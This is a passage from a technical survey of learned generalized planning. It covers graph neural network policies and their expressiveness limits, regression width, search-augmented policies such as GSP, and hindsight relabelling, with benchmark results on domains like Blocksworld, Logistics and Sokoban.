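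A shortest plan for the whole instance may begin with a step that is on no shortest plan for any single goal. In the paper's counterexample, each of two goals takes two actions on its own, achieving one after the other takes four, and a third route achieves both in three. A shopper who needs bread and milk could face the same problem if the bakery and the dairy are close and a supermarket that sells both items is slightly further away. Every rule learned from buying one item leads to one of the small shops, so the pruned search never reaches the supermarket.

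The other is that training may have missed a rule. For each goal fact, Moose's planner returns only one shortest plan, even if there are several. The only first step that fits into a shortest plan for the whole instance may come from a plan it did not return. If every plan for an instance needs a missing rule, the planner will report that a solvable instance has no solution.

The October 2026 paper on search with exponentially less space uses rules differently to control a search. An ordinary rule must be correct for every object that fits it, so the program never backtracks over it. A "choose" rule marks a decision where only one of the candidates has to work, and the program tries them in turn. In Sokoban, for example, pushing one box may make the puzzle unsolvable while pushing another does not.

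If a run involves k such decisions with at most B candidates each, the program may have to try Bᵏ combinations, so three decisions with ten candidates each give up to 1,000. *Learning How to Search for Plans with Exponentially Less Space* reports that programs of this kind solved 1,709 of 1,890 test instances, more than LAMA did, and most of them within a second. These programs look for any plan, while Moose's pruned search aims for an optimal one.

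## What a graph neural network policy can represent

The learners in the previous two sections produce rules that a person can read. A neural network learns its own features, so it needs neither a pool of features nor a separate plan for each goal. But its architecture limits which states it can distinguish, and its size limits what it can compute about them. These limits explain much of why it succeeds or fails in experiments.

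### One vector per object

A policy for a whole domain has to accept any number of objects, which rules out a network with a fixed number of inputs. Action schema networks (ASNets), an early design from 2018, solve this by building a separate network for each instance, with a unit for each fact and action. All actions from the same schema share the same weights, so weights trained on small instances also fit large ones. But these networks can get very large. With 100 blocks, the schema "move x from block y to block z" alone produces 970,200 actions. *State Encodings for GNN-Based Lifted Planners* explains that such networks are usually too slow for the searches they guide to compete with LAMA, and that most researchers have since moved to graph neural networks.

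The relational graph neural network (R-GNN) stores only one vector per object, which is a list of numbers. Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner (2022), in *Learning General Optimal Policies with Graph Neural Networks*, trained it to predict the length of a shortest plan. Their follow-up, *Learning Generalized Policies Without Supervision Using GNNs* (2022), allowed plans longer than the shortest and tested the network on eight domains.

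The input is the set of facts that are true in the state, together with a goal version of every fact that the goal requires. The network then computes a value for the state:

1. Give each object a starting vector of 64 numbers. Half of them are zero and half are random.
2. For each fact, feed the vectors of its objects into a small network that belongs to the fact's predicate. This outputs one message for each of those objects.
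3. For each object, pool all its messages into one vector by taking a smooth version of the maximum, number by number.
4. Feed the object's old vector and its pooled messages into another small network, which outputs the object's new vector.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 thirty times. Each repetition is one layer.
6. Transform the final vectors, add them up and convert the sum into a single number, V(s).

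If fᵢ(o) is the vector of object o after i layers, and MLP stands for a small feedforward network, the steps for a fact p(o₁, …, oₘ) are

message to oⱼ = j-th part of MLPₚ(fᵢ(o₁), …, fᵢ(oₘ))

fᵢ₊₁(o) = MLPᵤ(fᵢ(o), pooled messages to o)

V(s) = MLP₂(sum over all objects o of MLP₁(f₃₀(o)))

Nothing here depends on how many objects there are, because the weights belong to predicates.

Information travels across one fact per layer. Suppose C is on B, B is on A, and C is clear. After one layer, C's vector can record that C is clear. After two, B's vector can record that a clear block is on top of it, and after three, this information can reach A's vector.

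The policy is greedy. It computes V for every state that one action can reach and moves to the one with the lowest value. (Other networks score the actions directly, without evaluating each successor.)

### Two losses

Ståhlberg and colleagues compared two training losses. Let m be the lowest value among the successors of a state s that is not a goal. The main terms are

L₀: |V(s) − (1 + m)|

L₁: max(0, 1 + m − V(s))

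L₀ penalises any departure from the usual target in value-based reinforcement learning, where a state's value is one more than its best successor's. L₁ penalises V(s) only if it is below this target. Both losses also penalise values below the length V*(s) of a shortest plan or above twice that length, and nonzero values in goal states. The training is "without supervision" in that the network gets no example plans or exact target values, although V* appears in the bounds.

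For example, suppose a state is three steps from the goal, the network gives it the value 5, and its best successor has the value 3. L₁ is 0, because 5 is at least 1 + 3 and lies between 3 and 6, while L₀ is 1.

If L₁ is zero on every state of an instance, each greedy step lowers V by at least one, so the policy reaches the goal from s in at most V(s) steps. Its plans are at most twice as long as the shortest, the same limit that Francès and colleagues built into their rule learner. If L₀ is zero, V equals V* and the greedy policy follows a shortest plan. Both results assume that the instance has no dead ends, and neither gives a guarantee for instances outside the training set.

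### Results in eight domains

Ståhlberg and colleagues trained on instances small enough for a program to list their states, sampling at most 40,000 states from the larger ones. They trained five networks per domain, each for up to 12 hours on a graphics card, and kept the one with the lowest loss on separate validation instances. The test instances were larger but still modest by the standards of the 2023 competition. In Blocksworld, for instance, training used 4 to 7 blocks and testing used 9 to 17.

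They ran each policy in two ways. In one, the policy always moved to the successor with the lowest value. In the other, it kept a list of visited states and moved to the best successor not on the list. A run failed if it had no such successor or passed 1,000 steps.

| Domain | Test instances | L₁, no revisits | L₁, plain policy | L₀, no revisits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 20 | 100% | 100% | 0% |
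| Delivery | 15 | 100% | 100% | 80% |
| Gripper | 16 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Miconic | 120 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Visitall | 14 | 100% | 78% | 100% |
| Reward | 15 | 73% | 20% | 80% |
| Spanner, with walking back allowed | 41 | 73% | 58% | 58% |
| Logistics | 28 | 60% | 0% | 3% |

With L₁ and no revisits, the networks solved every test instance in five domains. The plans were also short. In the 35 Miconic instances that an optimal planner could solve, the policy used 1,170 actions in total, compared with an optimum of 1,164.

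The Blocksworld row shows the drawback of requiring optimal values. Optimal planning in Blocksworld is NP-hard, and the policy trained with L₀ to approximate V* solved no instances. With L₁, the network can instead learn the values of a simpler policy whose plans are somewhat longer than optimal.

### A list of visited states is memory

A policy that avoids visited states is no longer purely reactive, because its choice can depend on the list of states it has already visited, which grows with every step. Of the three properties in Bonet and Geffner's theorem, the list guarantees only that the policy is acyclic. The policy may not be closed, because it can still get stuck in a state whose successors are all on the list.

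The list made no difference to coverage in Blocksworld, Delivery, Gripper and Miconic. In Logistics, the policy solved none of the 28 instances without the list and 17 with it. But its plans for the 15 instances with a known optimum took 3,665 actions in total, nearly ten times the optimal 377. Plans that long suggest that the policy wandered through new states until it happened to reach the goal, which is closer to inefficient search than to having learned the domain.

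### Three objects in a loop

Ståhlberg and colleagues attributed the failure in Logistics to the logic needed to locate a package in a truck. The network has to combine two relations, that the package is in the truck and that the truck is at a location. *Symmetries and Expressive Requirements for Learning General Policies* (Drexler, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2024) gives a pair of states that shows the problem. Both states have two cities with one location each, and a truck and an aeroplane at each location. Package 1 has to end up in city 1 and package 2 in city 2.

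- In the *matched* state, each package is in the truck in its own destination city. Unloading both takes two actions.
- In the *swapped* state, each package is in the truck in the other city. Each has to be unloaded, loaded onto an aeroplane, flown across and unloaded again, so the shortest plan has eight actions.

In the matched state, each package is in a truck at that package's destination. In the swapped state, each package is in a truck at the other package's destination. The facts linking packages, trucks and locations therefore form two loops of three objects in the matched state and a single loop of six in the swapped state. But the objects have the same surroundings in both states: every package is in a truck, every truck is at a location, and every location is the destination of one package.

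Colour refinement, also known as the one-dimensional Weisfeiler-Leman test, makes this precise. The algorithm first colours each node of a graph by the node's own properties. In each round, two nodes of the same colour stay the same colour only if they have the same number of neighbours of each colour. The algorithm stops when a round separates no more nodes. In both Logistics states, the two packages always share a colour, and so do the two trucks and the two locations. Both states end with the same number of nodes of each colour, so the algorithm cannot distinguish them.

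A message-passing network updates each object's vector much as colour refinement updates colours, using the object's own vector and the collection of messages from its neighbours. If colour refinement cannot distinguish two graphs, a standard graph neural network gives them the same output, whatever its weights and number of layers. The random numbers in the R-GNN's starting vectors can loosen this limit for instances of a fixed size, but later versions set every object's starting vector to zero.

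Colour refinement distinguishes exactly the same graphs as C2, the two-variable logic that also limits the rule learners' features. *Expressiveness of Graph Neural Networks in Planning Domains* (Horčík and Šír, 2024) explains the effect of having only two variables. A C2 formula can describe a path of any length by reusing its variables, x and y, in turn. But once it reuses x, it can no longer refer to the object where the path began, so it cannot state that the path returns there. For example, "x is in y, y is at z, and z is the destination of x" needs a third variable.

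Horčík and Šír give a similar pair of states in Blocksworld. Both have two towers of three blocks, and the goal is to put each top block directly onto a particular bottom block. In the first state, each top block belongs on the bottom block of its own tower, and in the second, on the bottom block of the other tower. Again, the first state has two loops of three and the second has one loop of six.

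The difference matters because of the deadlocks that Gupta and Nau described. In the first case, each top block obstructs itself, so both must make an extra move and the shortest plan has six moves. In the second, the top blocks obstruct each other, so one extra move resolves the deadlock and five moves are enough. A standard graph neural network must give both states the same value.

### Distances and derived facts

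The networks failed in Reward and Spanner for a different reason. Information travels one fact per layer, so a network with 30 layers cannot measure a distance greater than 30. The largest Reward grids in the tests had 625 cells, and opposite corners of an open 25 × 25 grid are 48 steps apart. If the nearest reward is too far away, the network has no basis for choosing a direction. The same would happen in Blocksworld if the agent had to clear a block with far more than 30 blocks on top of it.

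Ståhlberg and colleagues addressed both problems by adding derived facts, which follow from the other facts in the state. For Logistics they added four kinds, including the location of a package inside a truck and the city where a package is. For Spanner they added a fact for every pair of locations where one lies further along the corridor than the other. A single layer can then find the distance to the exit by counting the locations ahead.

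| Version | Layers | No revisits | Plain policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistics, original facts | 30 | 60% | 0% |
| Logistics, derived facts | 30 | 100% | 14% |
| Spanner, original facts | 10 | 33% | 22% |
| Spanner, derived facts | 5 | 86% | 77% |
| Spanner, derived facts | 2 | 100% | 100% |

(The Spanner rows use smaller test instances than the earlier table, with at most 50 locations.)

The derived facts worked best in Spanner, where two layers did better than five, probably because the smaller network overfitted less. In Logistics, coverage also rose to 100%, but only when the policy could not revisit states, and its plans were still more than five times as long as the shortest ones. When it could revisit states, it solved four of the 28 instances.

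A person has to know which derived facts a domain needs, and there may be many of them. A corridor with 100 locations can add as many as 10,000 facts, which slows both training and testing.

### How often networks confuse states

Drexler and colleagues measured how common such confusions are. They listed all reachable states of hundreds of small instances from 18 domains or domain variants and ran colour refinement on a graph of each state. In 11 of the 18, colour refinement distinguished every pair of states that differ by more than the names of their objects.

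Marking each goal fact in the input as true or false in the current state fixes some of the other failures. In Ferry, for example, when two cars have different destinations, colour refinement without this *goal marking* cannot distinguish the state where each car is at its own destination from the state where each is at the other's, although only the first is a goal state. With goal marking, it distinguished all states with different shortest-plan lengths in 14 of the 18 domains. The exceptions were Barman, Grid, Logistics and Satellite. Marking does not help with the matched and swapped states, because neither package is at its destination in either of them.

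A stronger form of colour refinement colours pairs of objects and has the power of C3, the corresponding logic with three variables. It produced no confusions in any of the 18 domains. But the instances were small, so this result is not conclusive. Earlier work argued that Rovers needs three variables, yet Drexler and colleagues found no confused states in that domain. They suspect their instances were not varied enough.

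Confused states are rare even where they exist. Logistics had 131 confused pairs among about 38,000 distinct states. Blocksworld had about 50 pairs among more than 100,000 states, and goal marking removed all the pairs whose states had different V* values. This helps explain why the R-GNN solved all of its Blocksworld tests. If two confused states have different V* values, the network cannot represent V*, but a policy that accepts longer plans may still be possible.

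Horčík and Šír instead drew random states from larger instances, ran networks with random weights on them, and counted pairs of states that got the same output despite having different costs. They found almost no such pairs in Logistics, presumably because a random sample rarely contains two states as symmetrical as the matched and swapped states.

Sokoban was among the worst domains in their test. An encoding close to the R-GNN's produced an average of 1,508 bad pairs per instance, from samples of about 116 states. An encoding based on pairs of objects reduced the average to less than one, but the computation took almost five times as long. Most of the difficult domains have predicates with three or more arguments, which fit poorly into a graph whose edges connect two nodes.

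C2 is also only an upper limit for the R-GNN. *Relational GNNs Cannot Learn C2 Features for Planning* (Chen, 2025) shows that the original network cannot determine whether a two-place goal fact holds. For example, suppose there are two objects, a and b, and the goal is q(a, b) and q(b, a). In one state, both goal facts are true. In another, q(a, a) and q(b, b) are true instead, and the goal is two actions away. C2 distinguishes the states because the formula "some goal fact is not true" needs only two variables. The R-GNN gives a and b the same initial vector (leaving aside random numbers) and the same messages in both states, so it produces the same output for both.

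Chen tested this with 100,000 sets of random weights, and the two outputs never differed by more than 1%. He then trained the network on just these two states, with the correct values 2 and 0. In 10,000 steps the average error never fell below 1, the lowest possible for a network that gives both states the same value.

The argument also applies to the matched and swapped states after Ståhlberg and colleagues' derived facts are added. Each package has one derived location and one goal location, but the network cannot detect whether they are the same. This may be one reason the plain Logistics policy remained so poor. Goal marking solves Chen's example, and current networks include it, such as the one in *Efficient Lookahead Encoding and Abstracted Width for Learning General Policies* (Aichmüller, Ståhlberg and colleagues, 2026).

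### More expressive networks

The direct way to get the power of C3 is to store a vector for every group of three objects, but this takes memory cubic in the number of objects, and exchanging messages takes time proportional to its fourth power. *Learning More Expressive General Policies for Classical Planning Domains* (Ståhlberg, Bonet and Geffner, 2024) introduces R-GNN[t], which stores vectors for pairs instead. It is the earlier R-GNN with a different input, which includes artificial "triangle" facts that link the pairs (x, y), (y, z) and (x, z).

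In the matched Logistics state, one triangle links (package 1, truck 1), (truck 1, location 1) and (package 1, location 1). The last pair receives the message that the package is in a truck at that location, and its vector already records that the location is the package's destination, so the network can detect the loop of three. The number t limits which pairs can form triangles. With t = 1, x and y must occur together in some fact, and so must y and z. This version clearly outperformed the plain R-GNN. It also outperformed Edge Transformers, which have the full power of C3, so more expressive power does not guarantee a better policy.

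Keeping a vector for every pair of objects takes a lot of computation in large instances, since a Blocksworld instance with 488 blocks has 238,144 pairs. Aichmüller and colleagues therefore keep one vector per object and give the policy a short lookahead. A breadth-first search from the current state keeps only those states in which some fact is true for the first time in that search. The network scores all of these states in one pass, and the agent jumps to the best one, which may be many actions away. In Delivery, the search finds the route, so the network does not have to measure distances. Each package takes two jumps, one to pick it up and one to deliver it, however large the grid is.

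For instances with thousands of objects, Aichmüller and colleagues use a coarser novelty test that keeps fewer states. They report that their policies outperform LAMA on the 2023 competition benchmark. However, these policies are not purely reactive, because they run a small search before each jump in place of one long search.

### Regression width and the size of a network

A network that distinguishes two states may still be too small to compute what to do in them. *Graph Learning for Planning* (2024), a survey, notes that learned planners still fail in many domains solvable in polynomial time, partly because their number of layers is fixed. Mao, Lozano-Pérez and colleagues (2023), in *What Planning Problems Can A Relational Neural Network Solve?*, asked how large a network has to be. They describe its size by depth, the number of layers, and breadth, the largest number of objects that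 share one vector. Breadth corresponds to the number of variables in a logical formula. With 50 objects, a network of breadth 2 stores 2,500 vectors per layer, and one of breadth 4 stores 6.25 million.

Their analysis is based on *serialised* goal regression. Ordinary regression, as in Moose, replaces a goal with a set of facts that must hold together, and the set can keep growing. The serialised version works on one fact at a time. It chooses an action that achieves the fact and then achieves the action's preconditions in a fixed order. In a version of Blocksworld where a hand holds one block at a time, a rule for clearing block B when A is on top of it is:

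1. Make sure that A is on B.
2. Clear A.
3. Free the hand, while keeping A clear.
4. Take A off B.

The third step needs its extra condition because the hand may be holding the block it just took off A. Putting that block back on A would free the hand but undo the second step. A's position on B needs no protection, because the shortest way to clear A does not move A.

The width of a rule is the largest number of facts that the agent has to protect at the same time. If c is the set of facts that are already protected when the rule begins, and cᵢ is the set of earlier preconditions to protect while achieving the i-th, then

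width = |c| + max |cᵢ|

Here c is empty and only the third step protects a fact, so the width is 1. The definition also requires that any shortest way to achieve the next precondition along with the protected facts is also a shortest way to achieve all the preconditions up to that point, so that the unprotected facts can be safely ignored. A problem has regression width k if serialised regression can solve it using only rules of width k.

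If k is small, the search has few distinct subproblems. Each consists of one fact to achieve and at most k facts to protect, so with N possible facts there are on the order of Nᵏ⁺¹ subproblems, and the search needs to solve each only once. Mao and colleagues prove that a network can carry out this computation with depth proportional to plan length and breadth (k + 1) · β, where β is the largest number of arguments of any predicate. For Blocksworld, this gives a breadth of 4.

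A much smaller network is enough if a simple test on the state determines which rule to use. For example, if A is on B, the way to clear B is to take A off. The network then follows a single chain of subgoals instead of tracking every subproblem. This reduces the breadth to 2 in Blocksworld, while the depth depends on the length of the chain.

Applied to problems with a single goal fact, the analysis gives three classes of domain:

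| Breadth | Depth | Domains | What determines the depth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | Gripper | The robot can move directly between any two rooms |
| Constant | Grows with the instance | Blocksworld, Logistics, Rovers, an elevator domain | The height of a tower or the length of a route |
| Grows with the instance | Grows with the instance | Sokoban | The chain of boxes to move out of the way |

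Logistics looks easy here, with a regression width of 0, because the goal is restricted to one fact. If only one package has a destination, two variables are enough to find the truck containing it and then that truck's location. The confusion between the matched and swapped cases requires a second package. Mao and colleagues note that achieving several goals one at a time works in Logistics, Gripper, Rovers and the elevator domain if the plan need not be optimal.

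These results are upper bounds on the network size needed, so a smaller network may also work. In Blocksworld, for instance, a derived predicate "above" lets a single rule find the top block of a tower of any height, just as the derived facts in Spanner let two layers replace thirty.

### Testing the predicted depth

Mao and colleagues trained networks that store a vector for each object and each pair of objects. The training instances had at most 10 objects, and the test instances had up to 50. In the first task, the agent must select three matching objects, one of each type, which requires two steps of regression. In the second, a truck must navigate mostly one-way roads. In the third, the agent must clear a given block. On each of the last two tasks, the researchers tested one network with a fixed depth and another that repeated its layer more often in larger instances.

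| Task | Layers | 10 objects | 30 objects | 50 objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Select three matching objects | 1 | 20% | 2% | 0% |
| Select three matching objects | 2 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Find a route | 3 | 100% | 30% | 23% |
| Find a route | n/5 + 1 | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Clear a block | 3 | 100%, 2.9 steps | 100%, 10.2 steps | 100%, 15.7 steps |
| Clear a block | n/10 + 3 | 100%, 2.5 steps | 100%, 3.1 steps | 100%, 3.5 steps |

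The first two tasks match the theory closely. With 50 locations, the growing network has 11 layers and always finds a route, while the fixed one usually fails. But the researchers chose the formulas for the number of layers by hand, knowing roughly how long the routes would be.

Both networks always succeed in the third task, because an agent that keeps putting random clear blocks on the table will eventually clear any block. Coverage therefore doesn't reveal the shallow network's weakness. With 50 blocks, its plans are more than four times as long as the other network's, which suggests that it often cannot identify the tower containing the block it must clear.

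### Why Sokoban is different

In Sokoban, a worker pushes boxes around a grid of walls but cannot pull them. Even when the goal concerns only one box, several others may block its path. Moving one of them may free another or trap it for good, and no simple rule determines the right order. Serialised regression works only if the preconditions can be ordered so that achieving each one requires protecting only a fixed number of earlier ones. Mao and colleagues conclude that Sokoban has no such order in general, so its regression width has no fixed limit. A network built by their method would therefore need ever greater breadth, and with 50 objects, a breadth of 10 would already require about 10¹⁷ vectors.

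This does not by itself rule out a smaller network of some other design. Complexity theory provides stronger evidence. Culberson proved in 1997 that Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, so no policy that takes polynomial time per step and a polynomial number of steps can solve every solvable puzzle unless P = PSPACE (see the second section). This limit applies to R-GNNs, which take polynomial time to evaluate a state even if the number of layers grows in proportion to the size of the grid.

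Even a policy that always chooses good moves can need a very large number of steps, because some Sokoban puzzles have only extremely long solutions. If every solvable puzzle had a solution of polynomial length, an algorithm could check that solution in polynomial time, and Sokoban would be in NP. Because Sokoban is PSPACE-complete, NP would then equal PSPACE. Unless the two classes are equal, no polynomial bounds the number of steps a policy needs or the length of a list of the states it visits.

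A more expressive encoding does not remove these obstacles either. Horčík and Šír's encoding by pairs distinguished almost all the Sokoban states in their samples, but a network that gives two states different values may still have both values wrong. However, the hardness results concern all Sokoban puzzles together and do not determine how many puzzles of a given size a trained network can solve.

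## One trained network used as a policy and as a search heuristic

A network that scores actions can serve as a policy, by always picking the best-scoring action in the current state, or as a heuristic, by ordering the frontier of a best-first search. In *Learning to Search and Searching to Learn for Generalization in Planning*, Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner ran the same trained network both ways in their system, GSP (Generalized Search for Planning). Adding search lowered coverage in eight of the ten 2023 competition domains, even though search can go back after a mistake and a greedy policy can't.

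### Learning from the network's own searches

GSP uses a relational graph neural network like those in the previous section, with one extra object for each applicable action. The network computes a score Q(s, a) from that object's vector. The score is the negative of the estimated number of steps to the goal if the agent takes action a in state s, so an action that begins a five-step plan should score −5. One pass through the network scores all the applicable actions in a state.

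Training starts with an uninformed network and no example plans. GSP runs WA* on a training instance, guided by the current scores, and then uses the results to improve the scores. The frontier contains pairs of a state and an action, ranked by

f(s, a) = g(s) + w · Q(s, a)

where g(s) is minus the number of steps taken to reach s, and w is 2. The search takes the pair with the highest f and carries out the action. If the resulting state is new, it adds a pair for every action applicable there. Each pair it takes from the frontier counts as one expansion.

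The network then learns to match a target for each pair:

- The usual target is −1 plus the best score in the next state.
- If the next state has no applicable actions, the target is a fixed penalty.
- If the pair lies on a plan that the search found, the target is the usual one or minus the number of steps left in that plan, whichever is higher.

For example, suppose a plan has three steps left, but the usual target is −7. The target becomes −3, because three steps are enough. If the usual target is −2, it stays at −2, because a shorter plan may exist.

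The penalty applies only to dead ends where the agent has no actions left. A Sokoban player who has pushed a box into the wrong corner can usually still walk around, so GSP does not penalize that push.

GSP also chooses which instances to search. It most often picks solved instances where the search expanded more pairs than the plan has steps. It picks instances where the search went straight to the goal less often, and those it has never solved least often, because the network learns little from either.

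The researchers removed each component in turn and trained five networks per domain. Without the bounds from solution paths, the policy's average coverage fell from 97% to 36% in Spanner and from 96% to 74% in Miconic. Without the selection of instances, it fell from 83% to 63% in Blocksworld. Removing the dead-end penalties lowered coverage in Spanner to 72% but raised it in Childsnack from 33% to 53%.

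### Coverage with and without search

For the main comparison, the researchers trained five networks per domain for 12 hours each and kept the one that did best on separate validation instances.

| Domain | GSP as a policy | GSP inside WA* | LAMA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 100% | 79% | 61% |
| Childsnack | 41% | 29% | 40% |
| Ferry | 87% | 77% | 78% |
| Floortile | 20% | 28% | 13% |
| Miconic | 100% | 98% | 100% |
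| Rovers | 24% | 11% | 79% |
| Satellite | 61% | 33% | 100% |
| Sokoban | 14% | 32% | 44% |
| Spanner | 100% | 27% | 33% |
| Transport | 73% | 57% | 77% |
| Average | 62% | 47% | 63% |

GSP had a limit of 10,000 expansions or one hour per instance, whichever it reached first. The paper gives LAMA's limits as 30 minutes and 90 GB of memory, but for a puzzle benchmark discussed below. Aichmüller and colleagues separately tested LAMA on the same 900 instances with one hour and 90 GB, and it solved 65%, so its result probably doesn't depend much on the exact limit.

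The policy and LAMA solve almost the same share of instances on average but succeed in different domains. Running the policy first, and LAMA whenever the policy fails, would solve at least 75% of the instances. Using GSP's own WA* as the backup would guarantee only about 65%.

The perfect score in Blocksworld also depends on choosing the best of five networks. The five solved 83% of the problems on average, with a standard deviation of 24 percentage points.

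The paper averages each method's plan lengths over only the instances that method solved, so comparing the averages can mislead. In Rovers, the policy's plans averaged 380 steps and WA*'s averaged 17, but WA* solved fewer than half as many instances, probably the smallest ones. In Miconic, the policy and LAMA can be compared fairly because both solved all 90 instances. The policy's plans averaged 490 steps and LAMA's averaged 301. On an older set of 100 smaller Miconic instances, the policy's plans were shorter, with 158 steps against 196 for LAMA's first plans.

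### Puzzles where search makes up for the policy's mistakes

The researchers also tested GSP on puzzles, with a limit of 100,000 expansions or five hours per instance. In The Witness, the player draws a path that separates cells of different colours. The 24-puzzle has 24 sliding tiles on a five-by-five grid. PushWorld resembles Sokoban but has objects with more complicated shapes.

| Puzzle | Test instances | Solved by the policy | Solved with WA* |
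|---|---|---|---|
| Sokoban, 10 × 10, four boxes | 1,000 | 681 | 1,000 |
| The Witness, 5 × 5 | 1,000 | 667 | 1,000 |
| 24-puzzle | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |
| PushWorld, Level 0 | 200 | 93 | 200 |
| PushWorld, Level 1 | 63 | 5 | 48 |

Search is very helpful in Sokoban because one wrong push can make a puzzle unsolvable. The policy cannot recover from such a push, while WA* can take another pair from its frontier. WA* needed only 207 expansions on average to find plans of about 36 steps, so the network's guidance was good even though the policy failed on almost a third of the instances.

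The 24-puzzle shows that search at test time cannot make up for a failure to learn during training. GSP found no plan for any training instance, so it had no solution paths to learn from. *Policy-Guided Heuristic Search with Guarantees* (Orseau and Lelis, 2021) trained a heuristic with which WA* solved all 1,000 test instances. It doubled the search budget whenever training stalled and used simpler, faster networks.

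GSP can be slow even when it expands few nodes. On PushWorld's Level 0, GSP with WA* expanded about 1,800 pairs per instance and took 273 seconds, while LAMA expanded about 6,900 states and took two seconds. Both solved all 200 instances. The learned heuristic did produce shorter plans, averaging 18 steps instead of 24.

### Why search can make a good policy worse

Aichmüller, Hesse and Geffner give two reasons for the results on the competition domains. First, large instances have enormous numbers of applicable actions; the hardest Childsnack instance has 46,703,541 in its initial state. Second, the network is better at ranking actions within a state than at comparing scores from different states.

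A numerical example illustrates the second reason. Suppose state A is ten steps from the goal, and the network correctly scores the good action −10 and the bad action −12. The good action leads to state B, where the correct scores are −9 and −11, but the network gives −13 and −15.

| Pair | Network's score | f with the network's score | f with the correct score |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A, bad action | −12 | −24 | −24 |
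| State B, good action | −13 | −27 | −19 |
| State B, bad action | −15 | −31 | −23 |

The policy still picks the good action in B, because −13 is higher than −15. But WA* compares B's actions with the bad action left over from A, which now has the highest f, so it goes back to that action. With correct scores, it would have continued from B. Adding the same amount to every score in a state never changes the policy, but it can reorder the frontier.

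Every action is an object in the network's input, so each expansion is slow in instances with many actions. GSP's searches failed more often by reaching the one-hour limit than by using up their 10,000 expansions, and those that timed out averaged more than 0.36 seconds per expansion. However, the policy also has to score every action at every step. If the scores were perfect, WA* would expand only the pairs on a shortest plan and take about as long as the policy. The number of actions therefore cannot explain the gap unless the scores also contain errors.

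Results from domains with few actions support the second reason. In Visitall, an agent must visit every cell of a grid and has at most four moves at each step. On grids larger than those in training, the policy solved 94% of the instances and WA* solved 41%. In Spanner, the agent usually has few choices until it reaches the nuts, yet search lowered coverage on the competition instances from 100% to 27%. In Reward, another grid domain, however, search raised coverage from 75% to 99%.

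The paper also reports how many pairs WA* expanded on instances that it could solve with either GSP's scores or a classical heuristic called h_FF, which is one of the two that LAMA uses. These are probably the easier instances. Dividing the expansions by the plan length shows how far the search strayed from a direct path:

| Domain | Expansions per plan step | WA* coverage as a share of the policy's |
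|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld | 1.0 | 79% |
| Ferry | 1.0 | 89% |
| Transport | 1.0 | 78% |
| Miconic | 2.1 | 98% |
| Satellite | 13 | 54% |
| Rovers | 14 | 46% |
| Spanner | 70 | 27% |

Search reduced coverage the least in domains where the network guided it well on easier instances. In Spanner, WA* expanded 981 pairs to find 14-step plans, so the network's scores were already misleading on instances that a classical heuristic could solve.

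The puzzle results fit this explanation too. The Sokoban puzzles were the same size in training and testing, and WA* solved all of them. In the competition version, the largest training instance was an 11 × 11 grid with three boxes, while the test instances went up to 99 × 99 with 79 boxes, and WA* solved only 32%. The policy's success rate fell by a larger proportion, from 68% to 14%, so search was still worth using.

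In Rovers and Satellite, the network also cannot distinguish some states that require different actions. With the same limits, WA* guided by GSP's network solved 11% of the Rovers instances and 33% of the Satellite instances, compared with 31% and 67% when guided by h_FF, which needs no training. In Blocksworld, WA* solved 79% of the instances with the network and 12% with h_FF.

### Training a network to rank

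GSP trains its scores to match step counts, although neither the policy nor greedy best-first search needs exact counts. *Learning to Rank for Synthesizing Planning Heuristics* (2016) found that a heuristic's accuracy in ranking states predicts its usefulness in greedy search better than its average error does. *Optimize Planning Heuristics to Rank, not to Estimate Cost-to-Goal* (2023) argues that ranking is also easier to learn. *Graph Learning for Numeric Planning* (2024) gives an example of a heuristic that is exact on every state of a training plan but wrong about the neighbouring states, so greedy search leaves the plan. In the same example, a heuristic trained to rank the plan's states above their neighbours leads the search straight to the goal.

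Training on numbers does not guarantee good local rankings either. *Per-Domain Generalizing Policies* (2026) compared networks that score actions with networks that score successor states, using the same optimal plans and the same loss. The action-scoring policies did much worse on larger instances. With an added regularisation term, they did better than the state-scoring policies and were competitive with LAMA-first. *GADAR* (Mangannavar, Dugar and Tadepalli, 2026) attributes the original failure to scores that did not separate the actions clearly enough.

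GADAR is a single policy for many domains. It only ranks the actions available in each state, because distances to the goal have no common scale across domains. Trained on seven domains and tested on an eighth, the policy solved 22.6% of the instances on average, compared with 3.3% for random actions.

A network trained only to rank actions within a state would be a poor heuristic for WA*, which compares states from different parts of the search. To work as a heuristic, the network must also be trained on such comparisons.

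### Learning from failed runs

GSP uses search during training because an untrained policy almost never reaches the goal of a large instance by chance. Hindsight experience replay is an alternative that needs no search. When a run misses its goal, the method replaces that goal with something the run did achieve.

*First-Order Representation Languages for Goal-Conditioned RL* (Ståhlberg and Geffner, 2025) tested three ways of choosing the substitute goal. Suppose the goal is a tower with block 1 on block 2, block 2 on block 3 and block 3 on block 4, but the run ends with only block 7 on block 5.

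- *State HER* uses the whole final state as the new goal, including facts that have nothing to do with the tower.
- *Propositional HER* uses the largest part of the original goal that is true at the end. Here it finds nothing to use.
- *Lifted HER* replaces the blocks in the goal with variables, so it can use "block 7 on block 5" as a smaller goal of the same kind.

As the policy improves, its runs achieve larger parts of the goal, so the substitute goals become harder without anyone designing a curriculum. In a maze with a single target cell, propositional HER produced no successful run in 120 hours of training. Lifted HER could treat any cell the agent reached as the target, and its policy solved every test maze.

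The researchers ran the learned policies greedily, without revisiting states, on ten domains with 100 instances each. They report that propositional HER solved 82.4% of instances and LAMA 80.8%, but these totals count five domains twice because a second training setup used the same tests. Counting each domain once gives 77.1% for propositional HER, 72.6% for lifted HER and 71.3% for LAMA. Both policies lead LAMA only because of Spanner, where they solved every instance and LAMA solved none. Across the other nine domains, LAMA solved more instances than either policy.

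Relabelling handles dead ends poorly. In Childsnack, a run may use up the gluten-free ingredients before every child has a sandwich. The method still relabels the run as a success because some children have eaten, so the network never learns to avoid the mistake. Coverage in Childsnack was high only because the researchers could choose the best of ten trained networks.

In Delivery, a truck has to bring all packages to one place but can carry only one at a time. Random exploration almost never delivers two packages, and Lifted HER usually learned to deliver only one. It solved 12% of the instances. GSP's policy solved 93%, although its network for this comparison was chosen using some of the test instances.

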